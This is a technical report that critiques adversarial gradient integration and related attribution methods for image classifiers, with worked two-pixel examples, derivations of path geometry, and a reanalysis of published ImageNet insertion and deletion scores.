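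AGI avoids part of this problem because its baseline is an altered copy of the photograph being explained. No outline of a microscope can appear in the result, but the attack's pattern of small changes remains.

This report works through a linear model to check how that pattern affects the credits. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$ be the true class's logit minus a rival's, so the network scores the true class higher than the rival wherever $f$ is positive. A sign-based attack lowers pixel $x_1$ and raises pixel $x_2$ by equal amounts until $f$ reaches 0. The last two columns give the credits of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for $f$.

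| Input | Output | Adversarial example | Credits from the adversarial example | Credits from black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | (0.12, 0.68) | 0.24 and 0.16 | 0.6 and −1.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.9 and 0.6 | 1.5 and −1.0 |

When integration starts from the adversarial example, the first pixel gets 60% of the credit in both images. The attack moves every pixel the same distance in whichever direction lowers the true class's score, so each pixel's credit is that distance times the absolute slope. For a linear model, this is a rescaled saliency map, and it ranks the pixels in the same order for every image. A deep network's slopes differ between images, so its AGI maps differ too. But each pixel's credit still depends on how far the attack moved it and how steep the output was there, not directly on its brightness.

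The second pixel gets positive credit because it is darker than in the adversarial example, even though raising its value lowers the output. This credit legitimately reflects a difference between the two images, but a person looking at the map may take the highlighted pixel as something in the photograph that the network recognised.

Pan and colleagues could reply that they want to explain how the network separates one class from a rival, so the baseline should carry signal for the rival. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to keep the baseline's properties out of the attribution, but a contrast between two classes has to involve both. This answers the demand for a blank baseline, but it doesn't settle whether an adversarial polecat is a good stand-in for polecats. The image still looks like a koala to a person, and the tiny changes that made the network classify it as a polecat may have little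 to do with what distinguishes the animals. They do show something about the network, though, so the explanation may still be faithful to it.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) makes a stronger case for contrastive baselines, using a different kind of altered image. For a medical scan, its ideal baseline is the same scan without the disease. IG then attributes the prediction only to pixels that show the disease, because all the others match the baseline. In the experiments, attributions gradually worsened as the baseline moved from this ideal to computer-generated approximations and then to an all-zero image.

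An adversarial scan would not serve the same purpose, since a doctor would still see the disease in it. Being close to the ideal baseline in pixel values isn't enough either. If the diseased area is small, the original scan is very close to its healthy version, yet using the original as the baseline would give every pixel a score of 0.

### Why steepest ascent is not the shortest path

Pan and colleagues want a path from the adversarial example to the photograph that is straight in feature space, even if it curves in pixel space. They argue that a straight line through pixel space is the shortest path only in that space, whereas the network makes its decision from the features in its last hidden layer. A path that detours in those features might bring in information that distinguishes the image from other examples.

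If $\phi(x)$ denotes the features and $w$ a class's weights, the class's logit is $w^\top \phi(x)$, leaving out any constant. Its gradient with respect to the features is $w$ everywhere, so steepest ascent directly on the features would follow a straight line in the direction of $w$. Pan and colleagues conclude that backpropagation turns this line into the corresponding curve in pixel space, so that ordinary gradient ascent on the pixels traces the shortest path through the features.

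The last step is a mistake. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the features, the matrix of slopes $\partial \phi_k / \partial x_j$. Backpropagation gives the pixel gradient $J^\top w$. When the pixels move in that direction, the features move by $J$ times the pixel movement:

$$\dot{x} = J^\top w \quad\Rightarrow\quad \dot{\phi} = J\dot{x} = JJ^\top w.$$

This generally points in a different direction from $w$ and changes along the path as $J$ changes. The chain rule gives the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, but not the change in the pixels that would produce a chosen change in the features.

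Two pixels are enough for a counterexample, which is a calculation made here and not one from the literature. Let $\phi = (x_1, x_2^2)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so the output is $x_1 + x_2^2$. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2x_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2x_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad JJ^\top w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4x_2^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Value of $x_2$ | Direction of the pixels | Direction of the features | Direction required |
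|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.25) | (1, 1) |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | (1, 1) |

The features move in the required direction only when $x_2$ is 0.5. Before that the second feature grows too slowly, and afterwards it grows too quickly. If the ascent starts at the pixels (0, 0.25), it reaches about (0.69, 1), and the features go from (0, 0.06) to (0.69, 1). When the first feature is halfway to its final value, the second is 0.25, while on a straight line it would be 0.53.

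The path still curves if we use only the sign of the gradient, as the actual attack does. Both pixels then move at the same speed, so the features move in the direction $(1, 2x_2)$, which also changes with $x_2$.

An exception is that the feature path is straight wherever $J$ is constant, as it is inside one linear region of a ReLU network. Even there, the path points along $w$ only if $JJ^\top w$ is a multiple of $w$. The path can also bend at every edge between regions, and Lee and colleagues found such edges extremely close to ordinary images.

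The argument also needs a different output from the one in the identity. The gradient with respect to the features is constant for logits, but the true class's gradient equals minus the sum of the others only for probabilities. Ascending a probability $P_i$ in feature space means moving along

$$w_i - \sum_k P_k w_k ,$$

where $w_k$ holds the weights of class $k$. With only two classes, this direction stays the same, so both steps of the argument can use probabilities. With three or more, it generally turns as the probabilities change, and even ascent on the features themselves would follow a curve. Pan and colleagues remark that the last layer need not be linear because steepest ascent works anyway. The attack does still work, but the argument that its path is straight no longer does.

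Moving the features along $w$ requires a pixel step $v$ that satisfies $Jv = w$. In the example, this step is $(1, 1/(2x_2))$, which equals $(1, 2)$ at $x_2 = 0.25$. The gradient direction there is $(1, 0.5)$, so steepest ascent moves the second pixel only a quarter as far as it should relative to the first.

Martino and Tschiatschek address a similar problem in *FRInGe*. They plan a shortest path through the network's predicted probabilities and solve a system of equations at every step to find image changes that follow it. The image still follows the path only approximately. They point out that ordinary gradient descent ignores the geometry that the model imposes on the input space, and describe AGI as following steepest ascent in that space.

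A shortest path also needs two end points. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) fixes both and then searches for the route between them. For models with few inputs, the method connects sampled points into a network of short links, weights each link by its length times the average size of the gradient along it, and finds the route with the lowest total weight. For images, it adjusts a whole path at once, which gives only an approximation. These routes avoid steep regions where possible, while AGI always moves in a direction that makes the false class's output rise quickly. AGI fixes only the photograph and finds the other end as it goes, so it never compares alternative routes.

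Even a straight path through feature space would not by itself improve the explanation. Kavak and Wachinger show that when a model's output is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, every path between the same two end points gives the same attributions. The last layer is such a model if its inputs are the features and its output is a logit, so each feature's attribution is its weight times its total change, whatever the path. The path can still affect how attribution is divided among the pixels, because pixels interact in the earlier layers, but a straight feature path does not guarantee a better division.

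The mistake doesn't invalidate AGI as a method. Its attributions are still path integrals and satisfy completeness, apart from numerical error. A curved path might also give better results than a straight one for some other reason, but experiments would have to show this.

### The assumed link to integrated gradients

AGI produces one map for each false class. To explain the prediction as a whole, Pan and colleagues add these maps up, and they assume that

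$$\sum_{i \neq t} \mathrm{AGI}_i \sim -\mathrm{IG}.$$

The paper does not define the symbol $\sim$ or prove the relation. It argues by analogy with the identity for gradients that if recognising a class amounts to distinguishing it from all the others, then the explanations of all those distinctions should add up to the explanation of the class.

The minus sign conflicts with their own definition. AGI integrates the gradient of the true class's output from the adversarial example $x'_i$ to the photograph $x$. By completeness, the attributions for one false class therefore add up to

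$$\sum_j \mathrm{AGI}_{i,j} = P_t(x) - P_t(x'_i).$$

At the adversarial example, class $i$ has at least as high a probability as the true class, so $P_t(x'_i)$ is at most 0.5. AGI's total for class $i$ is therefore positive whenever the network gave the true class a probability above 0.5 for the photograph, and usually when it gave less. IG's total is also positive if the true class has a probability near 0 at the baseline. When all these totals are positive, the sum of AGI's totals cannot equal minus IG's total. With logits, an individual AGI total can be negative, because an attack may raise the true class's logit while raising the rival's even more, but there is no reason to expect this in general. Pan repeated the relation in 2022, including the minus sign.

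The sign probably comes from the zero-sum identity, which does give an exact result if all classes share one path. Integrating the identity along the straight line from a black image gives

$$\sum_{i \neq t} \mathrm{IG}_j(P_i) = -\,\mathrm{IG}_j(P_t)$$

for every pixel $j$, where $\mathrm{IG}_j(P_i)$ is the attribution for the probability of class $i$. Here the left side explains the false classes' probabilities. AGI explains the true class's probability instead, and uses a different baseline and path for each false class. The identity still holds at every point of every path, but gradients taken at different points have no reason to cancel.

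Removing the minus sign would not make the two sides equal. If the true class has a probability of 0.9, each completed AGI map sums to at least 0.4. ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 classes, so the maps for the 999 false classes would add up to at least 399.6, while IG's total cannot exceed 0.9. Averaging the maps would bring the totals closer, but it would not make the credits of individual pixels agree.

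AGI also weights the false classes differently from the identity. In the identity, a false class with a probability of one in a million contributes almost nothing, because the gradient of its probability is proportional to that probability. In AGI, the path towards that class continues until the network predicts it or the attack reaches its step limit. For the koala, toilet tissue can therefore influence the combined map as much as polecat does, even if the network assigned it a negligible probability.

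## How adversarial gradient integration is computed and how it scored

AGI runs a standard adversarial attack and keeps a running sum of gradients. It picks some false classes at random. For each one, it alters the photograph step by step until the network predicts that class, and it adds up the true class's gradients along the way. To get the final attribution, it adds these sums together across the chosen classes.

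### The search for one false class

Let $P_t$ be the probability of the true class $t$, and $P_i$ that of the false class $i$. The search that Pan and colleagues describe begins at the photograph, with an attribution of 0 for every pixel, and repeats these steps:

1. Stop if the network predicts class $i$, or if the search has already taken $m$ steps.
2. Compute the gradients of $P_i$ and $P_t$ at the current image.
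3. Choose a step that moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises $P_i$.
4. For each pixel, multiply the slope of $P_t$ by the step, and subtract the result from the pixel's attribution.
5. Add the step to the image.

In symbols, with $x^0$ for the photograph and $x^s$ for the image after $s$ steps,

$$d^s = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla P_i(x^s)\big), \qquad x^{s+1} = x^s + d^s, \qquad \mathrm{AGI}_{i,j} = -\sum_s \frac{\partial P_t(x^s)}{\partial x_j}\, d^s_j .$$

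The minus sign is needed because the attack moves away from the photograph, while the path integral runs towards it. Reversing a path flips the sign of every step, so the algorithm can add up the integral during the attack without storing the path.

AGI takes the same steps as projected gradient descent but omits the projection, so only the number of steps limits how far a pixel can move. It starts at the image itself, so a given image and false class always produce the same path, whereas the version of projected gradient descent in Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, can start at a random point near the image.

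### What the sign changes

Pan and colleagues define AGI with true steepest ascent, in which each pixel moves in proportion to its slope:

$$d = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla P_i}{\lVert \nabla P_i \rVert}.$$

The algorithm uses the sign of the gradient instead, because ordinary ascent can get stuck at a local maximum, where $P_i$ stops rising although another class still has a higher probability. The signed step helps mainly because it is much longer. It moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, so its length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ values, while a step along the normalised gradient has length $\varepsilon$ whatever the image size. For an image with 150,528 values, the signed step is 388 times as long and can jump over a small peak.

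Using the sign also lets the search progress when the false class has a probability of one in a million. The gradient of $P_i$ is then tiny, but its signs are still usable.

A less obvious effect is on the credits. Under true steepest ascent, each step gives a pixel credit in proportion to the product of its two slopes, so a pixel needs to affect both classes strongly to get much. With the signed step, the credit is

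$$-\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial x_j}\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

The size of the credit a pixel receives at each step depends only on the true class's slope, and the false class determines whether the credit is positive or negative. All searches start at the same photograph, so on the first step a pixel's credit is the same size for every false class. The sizes can differ only after the paths separate.

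With two classes, $P_i = 1 - P_t$, so the slopes of the two probabilities are always opposite and AGI adds up absolute gradients along the attack path, as in the earlier linear example. With 1,000 classes this is only approximately true, because some pixels raise or lower both probabilities together and get negative credit. Still, AGI is more like a saliency map than you would expect from its definition as a path integral.

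### Step size and stopping

Pan and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 and report a running time for a limit of 20 steps. They don't state the step's units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each step changes a pixel by about 13 of the 255 grey levels, and 20 steps in the same direction would take it from black to white. Their public code uses the same step size but defaults to 15 steps and 15 false classes, while its instructions list 20 of each as the paper's settings. Running the code with its defaults therefore tests a slightly different method.

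AGI's step of 0.05 is large for an attack. A tutorial for PyTorch, a neural network library, describes a well-known example in which a single signed step of 0.007 changed a network's prediction from panda to gibbon. AGI's step is about seven times as large, though the two may use different scales for pixel values.

If a search ends after one step, its map is just the gradient at the photograph with some signs changed, so integration hasn't corrected any of the faults of a single gradient. Pan and colleagues don't report how many steps their searches took, but many probably took several, because reaching one particular class is harder than reaching any wrong class.

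The search can end well beyond the closest adversarial example, because it moves every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that hardly matter, and its last step can overshoot the decision boundary.

The search stops when the network predicts class $i$ or after a maximum number of steps. On the way from koala to toilet tissue, the image may pass through a region where the network predicts wombat, and the algorithm keeps adding attribution there. If the search reaches the step limit first, it has not found an adversarial example for class $i$, but the algorithm still adds the attribution collected so far to the total, like any other map. Pan and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

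Smaller steps approximate the integral better, as they do in IG, but halving $\varepsilon$ also halves the distance a search can cover in 20 steps. More searches may then fail unless the user also doubles the step limit.

### Sampling the false classes

Running the search for all 999 false classes of ImageNet would take too long, so Pan and colleagues pick 20 at random and add up the 20 maps. Each step needs two gradients, one for the false class and one for the true class. An explanation can take up to 800 gradients (20 classes × 20 steps × 2 gradients), compared with the 20 to 300 that IG usually needs. Explaining one InceptionV3 prediction took about 15 seconds on a GTX 1080 graphics card. Pan and colleagues say that running the class searches in parallel cuts this to under one second. *MFABA* (2023) reports a later method that ran at least 181 times as fast as AGI on ImageNet.

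Pan and colleagues justify sampling by arguing that many contrasts share the same information. For example, what distinguishes a cat from a Labrador is similar to what distinguishes it from a shepherd dog. This is plausible for classes that resemble each other, but a random sample will usually miss the most relevant alternative. A sample of 20 classes out of 999 has only a 2% chance of including the one the network ranked second. If the network almost classified the koala as a wombat, AGI will probably contrast koala with classes such as teapot or lorry instead. Pan and colleagues suggest that a smaller sample might be enough if the classes were chosen by meaning, but they did not test this.

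Random sampling also means that two runs on the same photograph can produce different maps, unless both use the same classes.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose a network with two pixels assigns the true class when the score

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 - 1$$

is positive and a rival class when it is negative. Here $g$ stands in for the true class's probability, and $-g$ for the rival's, to keep the arithmetic simple. The input is (2, 1), where $g = 1$, and the step is 0.25.

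The slopes of $g$ are $x_2$ for the first pixel and $x_1$ for the second. Both are positive, so the attack lowers both pixels.

| Image | Score $g$ | Slopes of $g$ | Credit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | (1, 2) | (0.25, 0.5) |
| (1.75, 0.75) | 0.3125 | (0.75, 1.75) | (0.1875, 0.4375) |
| (1.5, 0.5) | −0.25 | search stops | none |

AGI gives the pixels 0.4375 and 0.9375, which add up to 1.375, but the score changed by only 1.25, from −0.25 to 1. The sum is too large because each step uses the slopes at its starting point, which are steeper than those further along. Averaging the slopes at the two ends of each step, as some later methods do, would give exactly 0.375 and 0.875.

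Smaller steps reduce this error, but they can also change where the search ends:

| Step | Steps taken | End of search | Credits | Sum | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.4375 and 0.9375 | 1.375 | 1.25 |
| 0.125 | 4 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.40625 and 0.90625 | 1.3125 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 8 | (1.6, 0.6) | 0.33 and 0.73 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

The step size in AGI affects the accuracy of the sum, but unlike the number of steps in IG, it also helps determine the baseline and therefore the total attribution divided among the pixels.

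The closest point on the decision boundary, in straight-line distance, is about (1.87, 0.54), which is 0.48 from the input. None of these searches finds it. The search with a step of 0.25 ends 0.71 from the input. It lowers the first pixel as much as the second, although the second has about twice the effect.

IG from a black baseline of (0, 0) gives both pixels a credit of 1, because the first pixel changes twice as much as the second but has half the average slope. AGI changes both pixels by the same amount, so their credits are proportional to their average slopes, and the second pixel gets about twice as much credit as the first. The saliency map at the input is (1, 2), which has nearly the same ratio.

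The signs of the slopes never change in this example, so both pixels fall at the same speed and the path is straight. Exact IG from (1.5, 0.5) would give 0.375 and 0.875, the same as AGI without its numerical error. AGI and IG from black therefore give different results here mostly because they start from different points. In a deep network, the signs change along the path, so pixels reverse direction and the path bends.

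A real probability would make the numerical error much worse. Suppose there are two classes and one step lowers the true class's probability from 0.99 to 0.4, which reduces the difference between the logits by 5. The algorithm uses the slope at 0.99, where the curve is almost flat. If the logits change at a steady rate, the credits add up to only 0.05, while the true change is 0.59. Completeness holds for the exact integral, but with large steps the algorithm's sum may be far from it, and Pan and colleagues report no check of the totals.

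Such an error doesn't change the ranking of pixels within a step, but it does change how much each step counts. Steps near the photograph, where the network is most confident, get little weight, and steps that begin close to the decision boundary get a lot.

### Scores on ImageNet

Pan and colleagues presented AGI at the 2021 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They compared it with IG from a black baseline and with the saliency map, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers from 2015, InceptionV3 and ResNet152. Better explanations have higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores.

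| Method | InceptionV3 insertion | InceptionV3 deletion | ResNet152 insertion | ResNet152 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Saliency map | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 1 class | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 5 classes | 0.503 | 0.043 | 0.475 | 0.052 |
| AGI, 10 classes | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 20 classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

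With 20 false classes, AGI's insertion score was almost twice IG's on both networks. AGI also scored higher than IG with only one false class, so adding up many maps cannot be the only reason for its advantage.

The comparison with the saliency map is less impressive. On InceptionV3, AGI beat it only when using all 20 classes, and then by just 0.024. This took up to 800 gradients, while the saliency map takes one. On ResNet152 the lead was a more convincing 0.096. The published averages have no measure of spread, so it's hard to tell whether the smaller lead is more than chance.

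The insertion score had not levelled off at 20 classes, although Pan and colleagues conclude that it converges as the number of classes grows. They point out that on InceptionV3, each extra class added about 0.014 up to 10 classes and about 0.003 from 10 to 20. The gain per class shrank, as it would for almost any average, but going from 5 to 10 classes and from 10 to 20 each raised the score by 0.029. On ResNet152, both doublings added 0.014.

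Pan and colleagues insert pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest, but they don't say whether they took absolute values first, which could also affect the scores. In tests of other attribution methods on three sets of photographs and two networks, Kavak and Wachinger obtained an average insertion score of 0.346 for the absolute gradient and 0.244 for the signed gradient. That difference is several times AGI's lead over the saliency map on InceptionV3.

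### The case for discounting deletion

AGI with 20 classes had the worst deletion score on both networks. On ResNet152 its score was double IG's, and AGI's score got worse as the number of classes grew. Pan and colleagues respond that all the deletion scores are small enough, and that very small ones mean less because of adversarial effects.

This concern is reasonable because blanking out a few scattered pixels can disrupt a network's prediction in much the same way as an adversarial attack. The probability may then drop sharply while most of the evidence is still in the image. IG's highest-ranked pixels tend to be scattered, which may partly explain its low deletion score.

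Insertion may favour compact maps for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, just as deletion may favour scattered ones. A few hundred scattered pixels on a blank canvas don't resemble anything in the training data, even if the network relied on exactly those pixels in the photograph. A compact patch is more likely to contain something recognisable. Kavak and Wachinger's averages show the same split between two of the methods. The absolute gradient scored better than IG on insertion (0.346 to 0.277) but worse on deletion (0.280 to 0.264, where lower is better).

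Pan and colleagues prefer the insertion score because they think it measures how well a method detects the target object. But a map can be faithful to the model without covering the object.

AGI's case doesn't actually depend on ignoring deletion. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Kim and colleagues later did for their spectral method, still puts AGI first:

| Insertion minus deletion | IG | Saliency map | AGI, 20 classes |
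|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.262 | 0.501 | 0.513 |
| ResNet152 | 0.232 | 0.351 | 0.443 |

On InceptionV3, however, AGI's lead over the saliency map shrinks to 0.012. The 2021 scores are good evidence that AGI beats IG from a black baseline on this combined measure, but weak evidence that it beats the saliency map on InceptionV3. They also don't show where the improvement comes from. Researchers still include AGI in comparisons, as Martino and Tschiatschek did in 2026.

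### Reading the heatmaps

The paper relies on pictures of attributions for much of its argument. Before printing them, Pan and colleagues clipped every method's values to the range from the 80th to the 99th percentile, then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They did this to hide weak attributions, which they considered likely to come from the background, and to stop a few extreme values from dominating the picture.

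In a map of 224 by 224 positions, this makes about 40,000 positions equally dark and the top 500 equally bright, whichever method produced the map. The pictures therefore show where the highest fifth of the attributions are, but not how large the others are. Negative attributions will usually be dark too. When Pan and colleagues call IG's maps sparse, they mean that the bright pixels are scattered instead of concentrated on the object.

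The cut-off also affects the koala example, in which part of the tree trunk is highlighted when AGI contrasts koala with polecat but not when it contrasts koala with toilet tissue. Each map comes from a single search. If the trunk's attributions were just above the 80th percentile in one map and just below it in the other, a slight difference would make the trunk look like evidence in the first map and not in the second.

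A better test would be to blur the trunk and check whether the polecat's probability rises relative to the koala's. Eriksson and colleagues ran a similar test with pairs of bird species.

### Two sanity checks

Some attribution methods produce convincing outlines of objects regardless of what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests to detect such methods. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, which should substantially change the attribution map. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, which should also change the map. Pan and colleagues describe the second test more loosely, as giving the same input a different label.

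They applied both tests to AGI and to guided backpropagation, an older method that passes only non-negative gradients back through the network. In the printed example, AGI's map changed clearly in both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its map stayed much the same when the label changed.

Guided backpropagation is a weak baseline for this test. Kavak and Wachinger later measured how similar a method's map for the correct class is to its map for another class chosen at random, on a scale where 1 means identical. Guided backpropagation scored 0.98. IG scored 0.61 and the absolute gradient 0.56, so the methods AGI was supposed to replace also respond to the label. Passing the check rules out one serious fault in AGI but gives no reason to prefer it to either method.

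AGI also has an advantage unrelated to faithfulness in such a test. It draws false classes at random, so its map may change between runs even if the network and the label stay the same. A fair test would use the same false classes before and after, or show that the map changes more than it usually does between runs. Pan and colleagues mention neither precaution.

### A straight line from the same starting point

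In one comparison, Pan and colleagues kept AGI's adversarial examples and changed only the path, integrating from each example to the photograph along a straight line. The resulting maps looked sparser than AGI's, and the researchers concluded that an unsuitable path can cause sparsity.

This is the paper's most relevant experiment for judging whether the curve helps, because both versions start from the same images. However, the paper includes only pictures of the results. Without insertion and deletion scores, we can't tell whether the denser maps ranked the pixels any better.

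The algorithm suggests another reason for the difference. Suppose the true class's slope for some pixel is 2 at one step and −2 at the next, and the false class's slope has the opposite sign each time. The attack lowers the pixel by 0.05 and then raises it by 0.05. Each move reduces the true class's output, so the pixel receives a credit of 0.1 each time. Because the pixel ends at the value it had in the photograph, it doesn't change along the straight line and receives no credit there.

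The attack sets each pixel's direction separately at every step, usually so that the pixel's credit is positive. On a straight path, each pixel's direction is fixed, so its positive and negative credits can cancel. AGI's maps may therefore look fuller because fewer credits cancel, whether or not the network relied more on those pixels.

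## A straight line from the nearest decision boundary

In 2021, the same year as AGI, Wang and colleagues also proposed integrating from an adversarial example to the image, but they used the closest adversarial example and kept IG's straight line. They developed the method while studying why networks trained to resist attacks have clearer saliency maps than ordinary networks. Their answer was that a good explanation describes the nearest part of the decision boundary, and an ordinary network's gradient often doesn't.

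### Which way the boundary faces

For a two-class linear classifier with the score $w^\top x + b$, the weight vector $w$ is normal (perpendicular) to the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues argue that only this normal vector faithfully explains the classifier's decision. Moving the image in many other directions would also raise the score, but moving along the normal crosses the boundary in the shortest distance. Since $w$ is also the gradient of the score, the saliency map is the right explanation for this classifier.

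In a ReLU network, the gradient describes only the linear region around the image. If no boundary passes through that region, the gradient is normal to the boundary that would exist if the region's formula held everywhere, and there may be no such boundary. Let the true class's score minus its rival's be

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1).$$

At the input (2, 0.8) both units are off, so $g = x_1 = 2$ and the gradient is (1, 0). There is no boundary at $x_1 = 0$, where this formula would put one, because the first unit switches on below $x_1 = 1$ and the score rises again as $x_1$ decreases further. The boundary has two segments, with normals (1, −4) and (−1, −4), and its closest point to the input is about (1.84, 1.46), at a distance of 0.68. The saliency map gives the second pixel a score of 0, but raising that pixel from 0.8 to just over 1.5 changes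 the predicted class.

Wang and colleagues see a sign of the same problem in real networks. Attacks that recompute the gradient after every step usually work better than single-step attacks, which would be surprising if the first gradient pointed straight at the nearest boundary.

### A bound on the error

Their Proposition 1 limits how wrong the gradient can be. Suppose that, within a distance $\delta$ of the image $x$, the gradient never differs from the gradient at $x$ by more than $\lambda$ times the distance moved. If the closest boundary point $x'$ lies within $\delta$, and $n$ is the gradient there, then

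$$\lVert n - \nabla S_c(x) \rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert x' - x \rVert .$$

The proof just applies the assumption to the point $x'$, so how useful the result is depends on $\lambda$. In the two-pixel example, the gradient changes by 4 as soon as the second pixel passes 1, which is 0.2 away. So $\lambda$ is 20 and the bound is 13.6, while the actual difference is 4. Lee and colleagues found that in ordinary networks the edges of linear regions can be extremely close to the image, so $\lambda$ may be too large for the bound to be useful.

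Wang and colleagues also use the gradient of the predicted class's logit for $n$, but the boundary between classes $a$ and $b$ is perpendicular to the gradient of $S_a - S_b$. If $S_a = x_1 + x_2$ and $S_b = x_2$, the second pixel never affects which class is predicted, so the true normal is (1, 0), while the gradient of $S_a$ is (1, 1). With several logits, the proposition therefore limits how much the saliency map changes between the image and the boundary, but not how far the map is from the boundary's normal. Using the softmax probability instead of the logit would mostly fix this, because its gradient is almost parallel to the gradient of $S_a - S_b$ where the two classes share nearly all the probability.

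### Why adversarial training makes maps clearer

Adversarial training replaces the training images with adversarial versions, so that the network learns to classify correctly throughout a small neighbourhood of each image. Wang and colleagues expected this to make the gradient vary less, bringing the gradient at the image closer to the one at the boundary. The average distance between these two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet50 on ImageNet. It fell to 2.25 for a network trained against changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value, and to 0.41 for one trained against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 3.

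These distances also shrink if the gradients simply get smaller. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training makes gradients much smaller. Comparing the angles between the gradients would have better tested whether they point the same way.

Another explanation for the clearer maps is that adversarial training makes gradients sparse, with most slopes close to 0. If an attacker may change each pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$, the most the loss can rise, to first order, is

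$$\max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} \nabla L^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right| .$$

Training against this attacker therefore penalises the sum of the absolute slopes. The gradients (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same length, but their absolute slopes add up to 2 and 1.41, so the sparse one is less vulnerable. If the attacker is instead limited by the straight-line length of the change, the penalty is the gradient's length, and the two are equally vulnerable.

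*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) argued that, in one-layer networks, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel shrinks the weights of weak features. This makes IG's attributions sparse, because each attribution is proportional to the pixel's weight times the distance between the pixel's value and its baseline.

Lunk and colleagues extended the argument to two-layer ReLU networks and a close variant of adversarial training. They let the training set and the network grow while the attack limit shrinks. In this limit, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises

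$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}},$$

where the first term is the average sum of absolute slopes and $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large the network's weights must be.

Their experiments match the theory. They measured sparsity on a scale from 0, when all slopes are the same size, to 1, when only one slope is nonzero. In two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, adversarial training raised sparsity from about 0.12 to 0.20. Deeper networks followed the same pattern, but only when the limit applied to each pixel separately. When the limit applied to straight-line length, sparsity stayed about the same or fell slightly. The network with the distance of 0.41 was trained with a straight-line limit, so sparsity is unlikely to explain its clearer maps.

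Clearer maps are not necessarily more faithful. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students to rate, from 1 to 5, how much a saliency map made them trust a classification. The average rating was 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones, even though the adversarially trained networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate. A test of faithfulness that removes the highest-ranked pixels gave nearly the same scores for both kinds of network: 0.22 and 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.20 and 0.23 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

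Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training made saliency maps steadier under noise added to the image, but less steady relative to changes in the logits. On Fashion-MNIST, instability relative to the logits rose from 11.03 to 13.12, perhaps partly because the logits change less in a robust network. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training brought it down to 11.77.

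### Two methods that use the boundary

Wang and colleagues wanted similar explanations for ordinary networks without retraining them. Their boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient of the predicted class's logit at the closest adversarial example $x'$. BSM describes only one segment of the boundary, so they also proposed boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), which is IG for the same logit with $x'$ as the baseline.

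The line passes through several linear regions, and the integral weights each region's gradient by the length of the line inside it. Wang and colleagues argue that a line from a black image crosses many regions with little relevance to the photograph, while BIG's line stays close to the photograph. BIG also uses whichever wrong class is nearest, whereas AGI uses randomly chosen wrong classes.

For the two-pixel example, with $g$ in place of the logit, the methods give:

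| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1 | 0 |
| IG from black | 0 | 0 |
| BSM | 1 | −4 |
| BIG | 0.16 | 1.84 |

IG gives no pixel any credit because the black image has the same score as the input and the first pixel's positive and negative slopes cancel. BIG distributes the full score of 2, mostly to the pixel that could most easily change the decision.

In a linear model with the single score $g(x) = w^\top x + b$, the closest boundary point lies along the normal, and BIG's credits are

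$$\mathrm{BIG}_j(x) = g(x)\,\frac{w_j^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

For the earlier model $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$, the two pixels share the credit in the ratio 9 to 4. Like AGI's ratio of 3 to 2, this doesn't depend on the image. When the score is positive, all the credits are positive, even for a pixel whose weight is negative.

### Approximating the nearest boundary

Finding the exact closest boundary point requires proving that no smaller change can alter the prediction. This problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Wang and colleagues instead ran several attacks and kept the closest adversarial example. For the ordinary ImageNet network, they ran projected gradient descent with seven different distance limits. They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is designed to minimise the size of the change, and AutoPGD, which adjusts its step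 size automatically.

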